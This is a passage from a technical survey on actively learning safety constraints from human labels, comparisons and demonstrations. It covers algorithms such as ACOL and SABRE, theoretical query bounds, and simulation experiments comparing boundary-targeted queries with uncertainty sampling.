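Lindner and colleagues prove their results for a problem they call constrained linear best-arm identification. The learner chooses from a finite set of controllers, each described by a vector $x$ of $d$ features. The reward $R(x)$ is known. The cost is a weighted sum of the features, $C(x)=\phi^\top x$, with unknown weights $\phi$. Each query returns the cost of one controller plus random noise. The learner may query any controller, including unsafe ones, because the trials take place in a simulator. It must find $x^*$, the safe controller with the highest reward, and may fail with probability at most $\delta$.

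For noise with a standard deviation of 1, they derive a lower bound on the expected number of queries $N$:

$$\mathbb E[N]\;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\max_{x:\,R(x)\ge R(x^*)}\frac{x^\top A_\lambda^{-1}x}{C(x)^2},\qquad A_\lambda=\sum_x\lambda(x)\,xx^\top.$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the share of queries that go to controller $x$. The numerator measures how uncertain the cost of $x$ remains under that allocation, and dividing it by $N$ gives the variance of the estimated cost. The denominator is the squared distance from $x$ to the constraint boundary. The maximum covers only $x^*$ and the controllers whose reward is at least as high.

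The proof considers which other weights would make a different controller the right answer. Under those weights, either $x^*$ is unsafe or a higher-reward controller that is unsafe under the true weights is safe. Both cases require some controller's cost to cross zero. If that controller is close to the boundary, a tiny change in the weights is enough, and the learner needs many readings to rule the change out. The bound grows with the inverse square of the distance to the boundary because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of readings. For a single controller with a cost of −0.1 and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is 424 readings. At −0.05 it is about 1,700.

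The difficulty of a particular problem is the minimum of the ratio over all allocations. It is at most $d/C^2$, where $C$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest controller. It equals $d/C^2$ when, for example, $d$ controllers have no features in common, all lie at distance $C$, and all have at least as high a reward as the best safe one. A reading on one of these controllers then gives no information about the others.

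### The ACOL algorithm

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm is called Adaptive Constraint Learning, or ACOL. It tracks the set $\mathcal U$ from the previous section, the undecided controllers that could still be the best choice. The version with the strongest guarantee works in rounds:

1. Choose the allocation $\lambda$ that makes the largest variance within $\mathcal U$ as small as possible. At the start, $\mathcal U$ contains every controller.
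2. Collect enough readings to shrink every confidence interval in $\mathcal U$ to a width of at most $2^{-t}$ in round $t$. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many readings as the round before, unless $\mathcal U$ has shrunk.
3. Estimate the weights by least squares from this round's readings alone.
4. Remove the controllers that are now clearly safe, clearly unsafe, or worse paid than the best clearly safe one.
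5. If $\mathcal U$ is empty, return the best controller known to be safe. Otherwise start another round.

Once the intervals are narrower than $C$, none of them can contain zero, so the number of rounds is about $\log_2(1/C)$, or four when $C=0.1$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of readings scales with the same ratio as in the lower bound, except that the maximum runs over $\mathcal U$. The learner cannot do much better, since it does not know in advance which controllers have higher reward than $x^*$.

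The theorem describes how label counts grow, but its constants are too large to make it useful for setting a labelling budget. For ten controllers without common features, all 0.1 from the boundary, the lower bound is about 4,200 readings and ACOL's upper bound is about 350,000.

An alternative is to reduce uncertainty about every controller evenly, whatever its estimated cost, which is the closest method in the theory to generic uncertainty sampling. Lindner's (2023) dissertation, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents a theorem that this allocation also finishes within the order of $d/C^2$ readings. In the worst case, then, aiming at the boundary reduces the number of readings by no more than constant and logarithmic factors.

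The gain appears when few controllers are close. Take ten controllers without common features, nine of them at distance 1 from the boundary and one at distance 0.1. Suppose a controller counts as settled when two standard errors fit between its estimate and zero. That takes 4 readings at distance 1 and 400 at distance 0.1. The even allocation gives all ten controllers 400 readings, 4,000 in total. A learner that drops each controller once it is settled needs $9\times4+400=436$. If all ten were at distance 0.1, both methods would need 4,000. (Lindner and colleagues' theorems give upper bounds for both methods, which alone would not prove that the even allocation is slower. In this example the arithmetic does.)

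ACOL can finish even sooner if the close controller has a lower reward than one that is clearly safe. It then stops sampling the close controller after the first few readings, and about 40 readings are enough for the whole problem. Classifying all ten would still take 436, because, as Lindner notes, finding the best safe behaviour takes fewer samples than classifying every behaviour.

### Uncertainty about the boundary and queries at the boundary

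The denominator of the lower bound contains the cost of the controller whose safety is in doubt, not the cost of the controllers that the learner queries. The bound is therefore smaller when the queries give low-variance estimates for behaviours near the boundary, and querying other behaviours may be the best way to get them.

Suppose a drive's cost depends only on how many seconds $u$ the car spends tailgating. Each second adds an unknown amount $b$ and the limit is 1, so $C(u)=bu-1$. The true value of $b$ is 1, and the learner needs to estimate it to judge a drive with 0.9 seconds of tailgating, which is near the boundary. One numerical reading of that drive, with a noise of 1, leaves an error of about 1.1 in $b$. One reading of a nine-second drive leaves an error of only 0.11, because the same noise is spread over nine seconds. A single reading far from the boundary therefore estimates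 $b$ as accurately as a hundred readings of the 0.9-second drive.

Safety labels behave differently. Under the logistic formula for safety labels, the information that one label on a drive of $u$ seconds carries about $b$ is approximately $u^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a "safe" label. For a numerical reading it is $u^2$. Estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly the following numbers of queries:

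| Tailgating in the drive shown | True cost | Numerical readings | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | −0.1 | 123 | 495 |
| 2.8 seconds | +1.8 | 13 | 105 |
| 9 seconds | +8.0 | 1 or 2 | 3,700 |

Almost everyone would label the nine-second drive unsafe, so the label hardly narrows down $b$. The most informative drive lasts 2.8 seconds, which is past the boundary. People still label it safe about 14% of the time, so the label is uncertain enough to be useful, and the drive's extra length magnifies any error in $b$. The best query is at the boundary only when labels are free of error, as in the line example at the start.

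In their driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues use yes-or-no labels but can still apply the theory for numerical readings, because they assume that the chance of an "unsafe" label rises linearly from 0% at a cost of −1 to 100% at a cost of +1. A controller at +0.4 then gets the label 70% of the time and one at +0.8 gets it 90% of the time, so repeated labels measure distance even far from the boundary. A person with a firm limit would call both controllers unsafe every time, so repeated labels would not show which one is farther from the boundary.

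### SABRE and labels that show only the side

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) assume error-free safety labels, which do not show how far a state is from the safety boundary. They illustrate this limitation with a linear safety function of one variable. Given noisy numerical readings of the function at two clusters of states, one safe and one unsafe, the learner can fit a line and classify nearly every state except those close to where the line crosses zero. Given only error-free labels for the same states, it cannot classify any state between the clusters.

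The SABRE algorithm learns which actions are safe in which states. The running example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll off a staircase. SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules and discards any rule that contradicts a label. The region of disagreement is the set of states where the remaining rules differ on whether some action is safe. It corresponds to the undecided region, but is found by eliminating rules rather than by using confidence intervals.

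People can label only states that the robot has already observed, so the robot first has to reach the region of disagreement. SABRE temporarily replaces the cleaning reward with a reward for entering that region, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy that maximises the new reward. The search includes only approved policies, meaning those that are safe under every surviving rule. The robot follows the chosen policy for a batch of episodes, and people then label the disputed actions in the states it visited. They can label "roll forward" at the top of the stairs as unsafe without the robot ever trying it. The new labels shrink the region, which usually increases the number of approved policies and lets the robot go further. At the end, SABRE restores the cleaning reward and finds an approved policy that maximises it.

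The robot never takes an unsafe action during training, and this holds with certainty. Error-free labels never eliminate the true rule, so a policy that is safe under every remaining rule is safe under the true one. The guarantee about performance is weaker, because the final policy's reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's only with high probability.

The number of labels grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten therefore takes at least ten times as many episodes but adds only a roughly fixed number of labels. The label bound also grows with the number of actions, the square of the episode length and the complexity of the class of rules.

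These guarantees need several assumptions:

- The true safety rule belongs to the class of candidates.
- The learner starts with one policy that is certainly safe, such as standing still.
- The reinforcement-learning algorithm can provably optimise any reward it receives.
- A limited number of policies can between them cover the states that safe policies reach.
- The region of disagreement shrinks in proportion as the surviving rules approach the truth.

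The last condition holds when behaviours are spread evenly along a line, because thresholds within 0.05 of the true one disagree only over an interval of length 0.1. It fails for some other classes of rules, for which Bennett and colleagues need a more complicated condition.

SABRE queries only actions whose side of the threshold is unsettled, and in that sense its queries target the boundary. It queries every such action it encounters rather than looking for the most informative ones. This may not need many more labels, since in the example of the line, random choices within the undecided interval needed 12 labels and perfect halving needed seven. In their small experiment, Bennett and colleagues compared SABRE with ordinary reinforcement learning that ignored safety, so they did not test it against another way of choosing labels.

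### Adding comparisons to safety labels

The inability to extrapolate becomes much more serious as the number of features grows. Suppose all the labels so far are "safe" and the learner knows only that the boundary is flat. It can be certain that behaviours inside the convex hull of the labelled ones are safe, but a flat boundary could still cut off any behaviour outside it. With many features, even a large set of labelled behaviours leaves most of the space outside the hull.

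Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, study a learner that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. Forbidding every "don't know" case is a strict form of conservative enforcement, in which the constraint gap consists entirely of safe behaviour that the system forbids. For behaviours spread evenly through a ball, they prove how the number of queries needed grows as $\varepsilon$ falls. In the first column of the table, $\varepsilon$ is the share of behaviours the learner misclassifies, and in the second it is the share the learner leaves undecided.

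| Queries the learner may choose | Mistakes allowed | No mistakes, but "don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels only | at least $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ | at least $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ |
| Safety labels and comparisons | about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | about $d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The table omits smaller logarithmic factors and constants, some of which depend on the number of features. With nine features and safety labels only, dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 multiplies the lower bound by about 6 if the learner may make mistakes, and by 10,000 if it may not. Comparisons remove this rapid growth, provided the learner also chooses its queries. If the behaviours being compared are drawn at random, the number of samples still grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon$.

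Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) show in *Active classification with comparison queries* how comparisons make extrapolation possible again. Their simplest algorithm handles behaviours with two features and a straight boundary. It draws 30 undecided behaviours at random and gets a safety label for each. It then uses at most 30 comparisons to find the safe behaviour closest to the boundary, $q$, and the closest unsafe one. The two neighbours of $q$ on the convex outline of the sampled safe behaviours are at least as far from the boundary as $q$ is, so moving from $q$ towards either of them never makes a behaviour less safe. Everything in the wedge between those two directions must therefore be safe, however far out it lies. The same reasoning gives a wedge of unsafe behaviours on the other side.

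Each round takes at most 60 queries and has at least an even chance of settling half the behaviours that remain. Settling a million behaviours would take about 2,400 queries on average. With safety labels alone, the worst case is close to a million labels. If the behaviours lie on a circle, for instance, a straight line can cut off any single one, so a long run of "safe" labels does not rule out one unsafe behaviour among the rest.

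This algorithm does not carry over to three features. Kane and colleagues construct sets of $n$ behaviours for which the number of queries grows in proportion to $n$ even with comparisons, because the comparisons come out the same whichever behaviour is the exception. They recover an efficient method by assuming that no behaviour lies extremely close to the boundary, or that the features have limited numerical precision. Under the first assumption, the number of queries is roughly

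$$d\,\log\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}}\,\log n,$$

where $C_{\max}$ and $C_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances from the boundary. Closeness costs only a logarithm here, whereas in the bound for ACOL it costs a square. The difference comes from noise. An error-free answer settles a close case at once, while a noisy reading has to be repeated until the errors average out.

The general theory is based on the inference dimension, the smallest $k$ such that, among any $k$ behaviours, the labels and comparisons on the others always determine the label of at least one. It is 3 for a threshold on a line, but can be infinite for flat boundaries in three or more dimensions. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses an average version, which Hopkins and colleagues introduced, to show that large random samples can still be classified with few queries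 in such cases.

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons to sort the behaviours from one extreme to the other, then uses safety labels to find the threshold by binary search. For 1,000 drives, sorting takes about 11,000 comparisons with the usual method, and the search takes about ten labels. Labelling every drive would take only 1,000 queries, so the method saves effort only if a comparison takes much less effort than a label. The paper's full algorithms sort smaller samples and fit a classifier to the results. The number of comparisons then grows with the number of features, while the number of safety labels hardly depends on it.

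To guard against mistaken labels, the search groups neighbouring behaviours in the list, labels several from each group it visits and takes a majority vote. The guarantee also holds if a small share of the comparisons are mistaken. Xu and colleagues count a comparison as mistaken only if it puts a safe behaviour and an unsafe one in the wrong order, so putting two safe drives in the wrong order doesn't affect the guarantee.

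The same paper also proves that comparisons cannot replace the final search. Comparisons leave the constant undetermined, so any method needs at least as many safety labels as it takes to find a threshold on a line. Of the proofs that combine comparisons and safety labels, this paper's gives boundary-targeted queries the clearest role. Comparisons establish the order, and the safety labels go to the part of the order where the threshold could still lie.

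### A theory of near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove a result that looks very much like the one for ACOL, but about comparisons alone. They describe each pair of responses by a feature vector $z$. The difference in score between the two responses is $z^\top\theta$, with unknown weights $\theta$, and the learner has to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair. Their ideal allocation solves

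$$\min_\lambda\,\max_z\,\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta|},\qquad H_\lambda=\sum_z\lambda(z)\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top,$$

where $p_z$ is the chance that a person prefers the first response. As before, uncertainty is in the numerator and distance from a dividing line is in the denominator. The factor $p_z(1-p_z)$ is new. It is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 when 98% of people would agree, so it discounts answers that the learner could have predicted. The same factor made the nine-second drive a poor choice for a safety label.

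Since the learner does not know $\theta$, the algorithm approximates this allocation in rounds, dropping each pair once the preferred response is clear. With high probability, the final model predicts every preference correctly. The leading term in the label bound is close to the best possible when no preference is too lopsided. If score differences never exceed 2, so that at most 88% of people agree on any pair, the term is within a factor of about 1.2 of the paper's lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors and an absolute constant. If the differences reach 5, the factor is about 19.

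Other terms can swamp the leading one. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that spreads queries evenly. With ten features, 100 pairs, score differences of up to 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up alone gives about six million labels. Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule without a warm-up, and it is probably more useful in practice. It queries the pair with the largest value of

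$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $D$ is half the width of the confidence interval and $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate. This is the straddle rule with a tie in place of the safety threshold. For $d$ pairs without common features, where one pair has a small score difference $\epsilon$ and the others have a difference of 1, they show that the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels. A rule that always queries the most uncertain pair needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$. The ten controllers above followed the same arithmetic.

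So the theory favours queries aimed at a dividing line over generic uncertainty sampling, but that line is where two responses tie. The two long-gap drives from the first section have costs of −3.0 and −2.9, so both are safe. Another pair, with costs of −0.5 and +0.5, has one safe drive and one unsafe one. The squared difference in cost is 0.01 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so at equal uncertainty the first pair needs a hundred times as many labels, none of which would help locate the threshold.

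The result would apply to the constraint if people labeled the safety of single trajectories, or compared each trajectory with a reference trajectory on the threshold, but Zhao and Jun consider neither case.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantees for ACOL, SABRE and Zhao and Jun's algorithm all require the true constraint or preference to belong to the class of models that the learner considers. Suppose SABRE considers only rules of the form "safe if the gap exceeds a certain number of metres". Once people have labelled a 40-metre gap as safe, every rule consistent with that label also classifies a 200-metre gap as safe. People might object to a car that hangs so far back in heavy traffic that others keep cutting in, but SABRE would permit this and would never ask about it, because none of the remaining rules classifies it as unsafe. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence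 on a correct class a major limitation of their work.

Boundary-targeted queries make this kind of error harder to discover, because they only cover behaviours where the model already places the boundary or is uncertain about it. Occasional labels on random behaviours would provide a check, but the proofs give no reason to collect them, because they are mostly wasted if the model class is correct. Distant queries carry a related risk, since the nine-second drive is worth a hundred boundary queries only if nine seconds of tailgating is exactly ten times as bad as 0.9 seconds.

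ACOL and Zhao and Jun's algorithm also depend on valid confidence intervals. The tighter intervals are valid only if earlier labels did not influence the choice of queries, but both algorithms use earlier labels to choose queries. ACOL therefore discards old labels after each round. Zhao and Jun's algorithm repeats all the queries from its main rounds at the end and fits the final model to the new labels. The greedy version of ACOL keeps all its data and uses intervals that are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. With 100 features, the intervals are ten times as wide, and it takes a hundred times as many labels to compensate. In their driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues cut the number of labels from about 100,000 to about 1,000 by tuning the intervals by hand, but this lost the guarantee. Ensemble disagreement, the usual substitute in neural networks, has no such guarantee either.

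Finally, the learner must be able to make the queries that the theory requires. Halving the line requires finding or generating a behaviour at the midpoint. ACOL can query any controller in its set because unsafe ones do no harm in a simulator, while SABRE has to reach a state safely before anyone can label it. Xu and colleagues' method needs people to compare any two behaviours in the pool. For language models, labellers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so the search with safety labels would have to start again for every prompt unless a model linked the prompts.

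## Simulation experiments with simulated labellers

In a simulation, the researcher writes the true constraint, and a short program answers each query by computing the true cost. The researcher can check the learned constraint against the true one, which is impossible when the constraint exists only in people's judgement. These experiments show how the selection rules perform where the proofs give only loose bounds. Few compare boundary-targeted queries directly with generic uncertainty sampling, and most change something else at the same time.

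### ACOL against even querying

Lindner and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They compared ACOL, which concentrates on undecided controllers that could still be the best choice, with two methods that ignore the threshold when choosing queries. Uniform querying gives every controller the same number of readings. G-allocation is the even allocation from the previous section and the closest of the three to generic uncertainty sampling. They scored each method by the number of readings it needed to identify the best safe controller.

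Lindner and colleagues' first task has many features that do not affect the constraint. With ten features, there are eleven controllers. Nine each have their own feature, a cost of −1 and no reward. The last two share the tenth feature, the only one that affects the cost, and lie 0.05 on either side of the threshold. When Lindner and colleagues added more irrelevant features, uniform querying and G-allocation needed more readings, but the number ACOL needed stayed flat (medians over 30 runs).

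The arithmetic is the same as for the ten controllers in the previous section. G-allocation divides the readings equally among the features, so going from ten features to twenty roughly doubles the total. ACOL soon drops the irrelevant controllers, which are 20 times as far from the threshold as the other two, so adding ten more barely changes its total.

This task was designed to suit ACOL. In a second task, Lindner and colleagues drew the controllers' features at random from the surface of a sphere. They set the constraint weights to the difference between the features of the two most similar controllers, which puts those two on opposite sides of the boundary at equal distances from it. ACOL again beat both alternatives at every setting, and came close to an ideal method that uses the true costs to plan its readings.

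Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the settled controllers, and less from choosing carefully among the rest. A version that picked undecided controllers at random did quite well in some tasks. Another version, which always picked the undecided controller with the highest reward, beat greedy ACOL on the sphere, but greedy ACOL did as well or better everywhere else. The line example in the previous section showed the same pattern.

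Lindner and colleagues also tested a learner that queries only controllers already known to be safe, as a learner must if its trials take place on a real road. It needed far more readings than greedy ACOL on a simple one-dimensional task and got stuck on all the others. Part of ACOL's advantage therefore comes from querying on both sides of the boundary, and a system without a simulator would lose that part.

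The driving task uses a three-lane highway with one other car. The true cost combines six driving rules, with the largest weight on keeping away from the other car. ACOL needed about 100,000 labels, the fewest of all the methods with a guarantee, but at ten seconds per label, a person would still take roughly 280 hours to provide them. With tuned intervals, it needed about 1,000 labels, which would take less than three hours. Greedy ACOL remained the most efficient method.

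Tuning the interval width gives up the bound on the chance of picking the wrong controller, which may be unsafe. It also relies on information that a real project would lack. For the driving task, Lindner and colleagues tried a range of widths and plotted how often each led to the correct controller. Above a certain width, every run was correct. Somebody learning a constraint from people could not make this plot, because they would not know the correct controller. They could choose the width using invented constraints in a simulator, but they would have to assume that the real constraint is no harder to learn than the invented ones.

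These experiments test boundary targeting combined with ACOL's rule of ignoring controllers with too little reward. In the task with irrelevant features, the threshold alone excludes the nine irrelevant controllers, so the reward rule explains little of the result. The reward rule may explain more in the other tasks. The score was the number of readings needed to find one controller, so the results don't show the size of the constraint gap for the other controllers.

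Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, take the connection with reward further. Their algorithm also looks for the best safe option, and weighs how hard it is to show that an option is unsafe against how hard it is to show that it is worse than another. An option just over the threshold may be very hard to prove unsafe but easy to reject because it performs badly. They report good results on synthetic and real data. As with ACOL, though, this approach leaves the constraint uncertain wherever the reward is low.

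### Novel trajectories against uncertain predictions

Chirra and colleagues compared selection rules inside a complete reinforcement-learning system called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). The agent collects trajectories, a simulated labeller judges some of them, the system retrains the cost model and improves the policy, and the cycle repeats. The cost model is a single neural network that estimates the probability that each state is safe, and states below 50% count as unsafe.

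Their own rule, novelty sampling, does not use these probabilities. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a binary code that similar states tend to share. A state is novel if its code has not yet appeared in any labelled trajectory. The labeller sees every trajectory that contains at least a set number of novel states, so the number of queries falls as the agent visits fewer novel states.

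The alternatives were random selection and entropy sampling, which picks the trajectories whose states have the highest average entropy according to the network. Chirra and colleagues tested each with both a constant and a decreasing number of queries per round. Novelty sampling made about 1,950 queries on average, so they gave the other methods a budget of 2,000. Entropy sampling beat random selection, decreasing schedules beat constant ones, and novelty sampling beat all four combinations. The results are averages over only three independent training runs. They also compared the methods on Biased Pendulum, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, with about 3,600 queries for novelty sampling and 4,000 for the others.

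Entropy sampling resembles the smallest-distance rule, which queries near the *estimated* boundary whether or not more labels would move it. A state's entropy is highest when its predicted probability of being safe is 50%, which is this cost model's boundary. Entropy sampling's worse performance is therefore evidence against this crude form of boundary targeting. It is weaker evidence against the straddle rule and ACOL, which also require a measure of the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

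The result is also evidence against relying on the model's own uncertainty to choose queries. Suppose the network has been trained on a hundred labels for states right at the limit and gives them a 50% chance of being safe. It has no labels for driving on ice, but extrapolates from dry roads and gives those states a 99% chance. The entropy is 1 bit at the limit and 0.08 bits on the ice, so entropy sampling selects another state at the limit. Novelty sampling selects a state on the ice because it uses a record of which states have labels, which the network's overconfidence does not affect.

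Chirra and colleagues tested whether the network does worse on unfamiliar states by training it for 250,000 steps and then having it predict labels for the next 50,000. It was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones. This result supports querying novel trajectories, although it doesn't show that the network was confident when it was wrong.

Novelty sampling's lead may have other explanations. It adapts the number of queries to each run, while the shrinking schedules followed a fixed formula. Averaging entropy over a trajectory also hides isolated uncertain states. A trajectory of 1,000 states with one completely uncertain state and 999 certain ones has an average entropy of 0.001 bits, so entropy sampling would pass over it even if the uncertain state were the important one. The comparison also did not include ensembles or information gain, which separate model uncertainty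 from inherent ambiguity. Chirra and colleagues avoided ensembles because of the computation needed to train several networks.

The number of queries can also understate the number of labels, because a query in this system is a whole trajectory and the labeller may judge it in many pieces. On Biased Pendulum, each trajectory gets a single label. On Point Goal, a harder task in which the agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles, RLSF showed the labeller about 7,900 trajectories and collected a label for each of the 1,000 states in each one. A program can easily provide the resulting total of about 7.9 million labels, but people could not.

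Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, again select queries using the model's own uncertainty, but need only coarse labels. Their labeller accepts or rejects a whole trajectory, or its opening part, and the system infers which steps probably caused a rejection. For each step, a network predicts how much the chance that the trajectory is still acceptable falls, along with a spread for that prediction. The system uses the spread to choose trajectories for labelling. This is generic uncertainty sampling, since the spread does not depend on how close a trajectory is to being rejected. Across 12 simulated tasks, Low and colleagues found that their method needed substantially fewer labels than a baseline that was also given neither the cost nor the threshold. The method and the baseline differ in more than how they select queries, so the saving does not contradict the result for RLSF.

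### Labels on the agent's current behaviour

A system may not need a special rule to get labels near the boundary. Most constrained reinforcement learning adds the cost to the objective with a weight $\lambda$, so that the agent maximises

$$R(\tau)-\lambda\,C(\tau).$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the threshold, which makes the agent more careful, and lowers it while the average cost is below the threshold, which leads the agent to take more risks. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, as moving faster usually does, the average cost settles close to the threshold, so a random sample of the agent's current behaviour already comes from around the boundary.

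Agents that Li and colleagues trained on the true cost ended with average costs close to the limits. On three navigation tasks with limits of 20, 35 and 40, the averages were 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3. On three locomotion tasks, all with a limit of 5, they were 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0.

Li and colleagues' own method, PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning), gets 18,000 of its 20,000 queries before policy training begins, by drawing trajectories at random from another agent's runs. The remaining 2,000 cover what the new agent does during training. Neither stage selects queries for being near the threshold, so PbCRL does not test boundary-targeted queries. The first 18,000 queries are still not a neutral sample, because their trajectories come from a type of agent that trains on the true cost and moves towards the true boundary. Nobody could therefore produce this dataset for a constraint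 that was still unknown.

The main novelty of PbCRL is its dead zone, a margin $\delta$ that changes how the cost model learns from unsafe trajectories:

$$P(\tau\text{ labelled unsafe})=\sigma\big(C(\tau)-\delta\big).$$

For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1, the standard formula gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 73%. With $\delta=1$ the probability is 50%, so each training step pushes the cost up almost twice as hard. Learned costs therefore spread further above zero, which counteracts the tendency of Bradley–Terry models to underestimate the costs of the worst trajectories.

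During policy training, the system adjusts $\delta$ until the model and the labeller classify the same number of trajectories as unsafe. These numbers can match even when the model makes errors, for example if it forbids ten safe trajectories and allows ten unsafe ones.

These results, averaged over five seeds, are for the Goal task, where the agent must reach a series of targets without colliding with obstacles and the average cost may not exceed 20.

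| Training signal | Queries | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | none | 20.70 | 23.50 |
| PbCRL | 18,000 before and 2,000 during policy training | 18.50 | 23.41 |
| PbCRL without online labels | not stated | 22.70 | 24.79 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 20,000 | 26.97 | 24.26 |
| RLSF | 20,000 | 8.20 | 5.78 |

The online labels appear to help, since the cost is 2.7 above the limit without them and 1.5 below it with them. Li and colleagues gave every method in their main comparison, including PbCRL and the standard model, a total of 20,000 queries, but the version without online labels may have used only the 18,000 earlier ones. The online stage also recalibrates the dead zone. The improvement could come from labelling current behaviour, from having more labels or from the recalibrated dead zone, and the experiment does not separate these. A fair test would give both versions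 20,000 labels and the same recalibration. On Push, where the agent has to move a box, the cost was 34.9 with online labels and 37.5 without, against a limit of 35, but the spread between seeds was larger than this difference.

The dead zone made a bigger difference than the online labels. With $\delta$ set to zero, PbCRL's cost on Goal was 28.05, almost ten higher than with $\delta=1$ and close to the 26.97 of the standard model, which Li and colleagues trained with labels collected throughout policy training. So without the dead zone, it made little difference whether most of the labels came from earlier runs or from the agent's current behaviour, and the agent broke the limit in both cases.

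Sampling from the policy can go wrong because the agent moves to the boundary of the *learned* constraint, which may be in the wrong place. Under the standard model, the agent's average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the threshold of zero, but its true cost was 7 over the limit. Better classification would not necessarily have helped. On Button, the hardest of the three navigation tasks, the standard model classified 82% of trajectories correctly and PbCRL's model 80%, yet the true cost was 50.8 under the standard model and 37.5 under PbCRL's, against a limit of 40. The pile-up example in the first section shows how this can happen.

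RLSF erred in the opposite direction, with a true cost of 8.2 and very little reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to its labels on long segments. In Chirra and colleagues' own experiments on a similar task, every state had a label, and RLSF earned about as much reward as an agent with access to the true cost. The low score in the table therefore reflects the coarse labels at least as much as novelty sampling.

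Even when the learned boundary is accurate, the policy samples only part of it. An agent rewarded for driving fast will produce many trajectories near the speed limit and perhaps none near the limit for reversing. If the task changes to parking, the existing labels may provide little information about the part of the constraint that now matters.

All these labels came from a program that makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues also tested PbCRL with noise in the preference labels. They measured the distance between the distributions of learned and true costs, which is zero for a perfect match. On Goal, this distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10% noise and 82.8 with 30%, at which point the standard model did slightly better, at 79.6. People's mistakes may also cluster around the threshold, which noise spread across all the labels would not capture.

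### Demonstrations that press against the boundary

The clearest result in favour of querying at the constraint boundary comes from learning from demonstrations rather than preferences. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) asks a demonstrator for a path between two points that avoids a forbidden region. The demonstrator knows the region and takes a short, smooth path, so the path must be touching the boundary where it bends around something invisible to the learner.

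The algorithm chooses the start and the goal so that the path will touch the boundary somewhere useful:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the boundary points found so far.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from it, each with its own boundary.
3. On each of these boundaries, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Place a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary at that point.
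5. Get the demonstration, extract the points where it touches the true boundary, and repeat.

Step 3 combines the two criteria that the straddle rule trades off. Among the points on a possible boundary, the algorithm queries the one with the largest variance. Because the boundaries are drawn at random, they can pass through points that are not on the best single estimate of the boundary.

Qiu and colleagues tested the learned constraints on points spread at random over the whole space. In the hardest of three tasks with a simulated wheeled vehicle, their method classified 99.56% of 2,500 points correctly (11 errors), compared with 94.92% (127 errors) for random queries. With a simulated quadcopter, it classified 99.19% of 27,000 points correctly (about 220 errors), compared with 94.23% (about 1,560 errors). Both methods classified most of the interior of the obstacles correctly, and random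 queries led to errors mainly near the edges. Qiu and colleagues' method also learned a more accurate constraint than random queries did for a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and on the physical arm.

This experiment tests boundary targeting itself, and it measures the accuracy of the constraint, not just success at one task. But random selection was the only baseline, so the experiment cannot show whether querying where the Gaussian process was most uncertain would have worked as well. A demonstration also gives much more information than a safety label, because it supplies exact points on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces, whereas a label shows only which side of the boundary a trajectory is on. In the simulations, an optimisation program produced the demonstrations, and a person's path would touch the boundary less exactly.

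### Errors that the model is sure about

The most serious objection to boundary-targeted queries is that they never revisit behaviour that the model confidently misjudges. Suppose every labelled drive took place on a dry road. A fast drive on a wet road has a true cost of +1, but the model estimates −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its interval runs from −4 to −2, so conservative enforcement allows it. With $\kappa=2$, its straddle score is $2\times0.5-3=-2$. Trajectory E from the earlier example scores −0.06, so the system would query E again before the wet-road drive, even though E's safety is already settled.

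The error here is as much in the standard deviation as in the estimate. If the model gave a standard deviation of 2 to reflect how unfamiliar wet roads were, the interval would run from −7 to +1. The drive would be undecided, conservative enforcement would forbid it, and its straddle score of +1 would put it near the front of the queue. Boundary targeting therefore revisits such cases when the intervals are well calibrated. A rule that queries the largest standard deviation would also overlook the wet road if the model gave a standard deviation of 0.5. The objection applies to any rule that relies on an overconfident model, but it affects boundary targeting more, because an estimate far from zero lowers the score even further.

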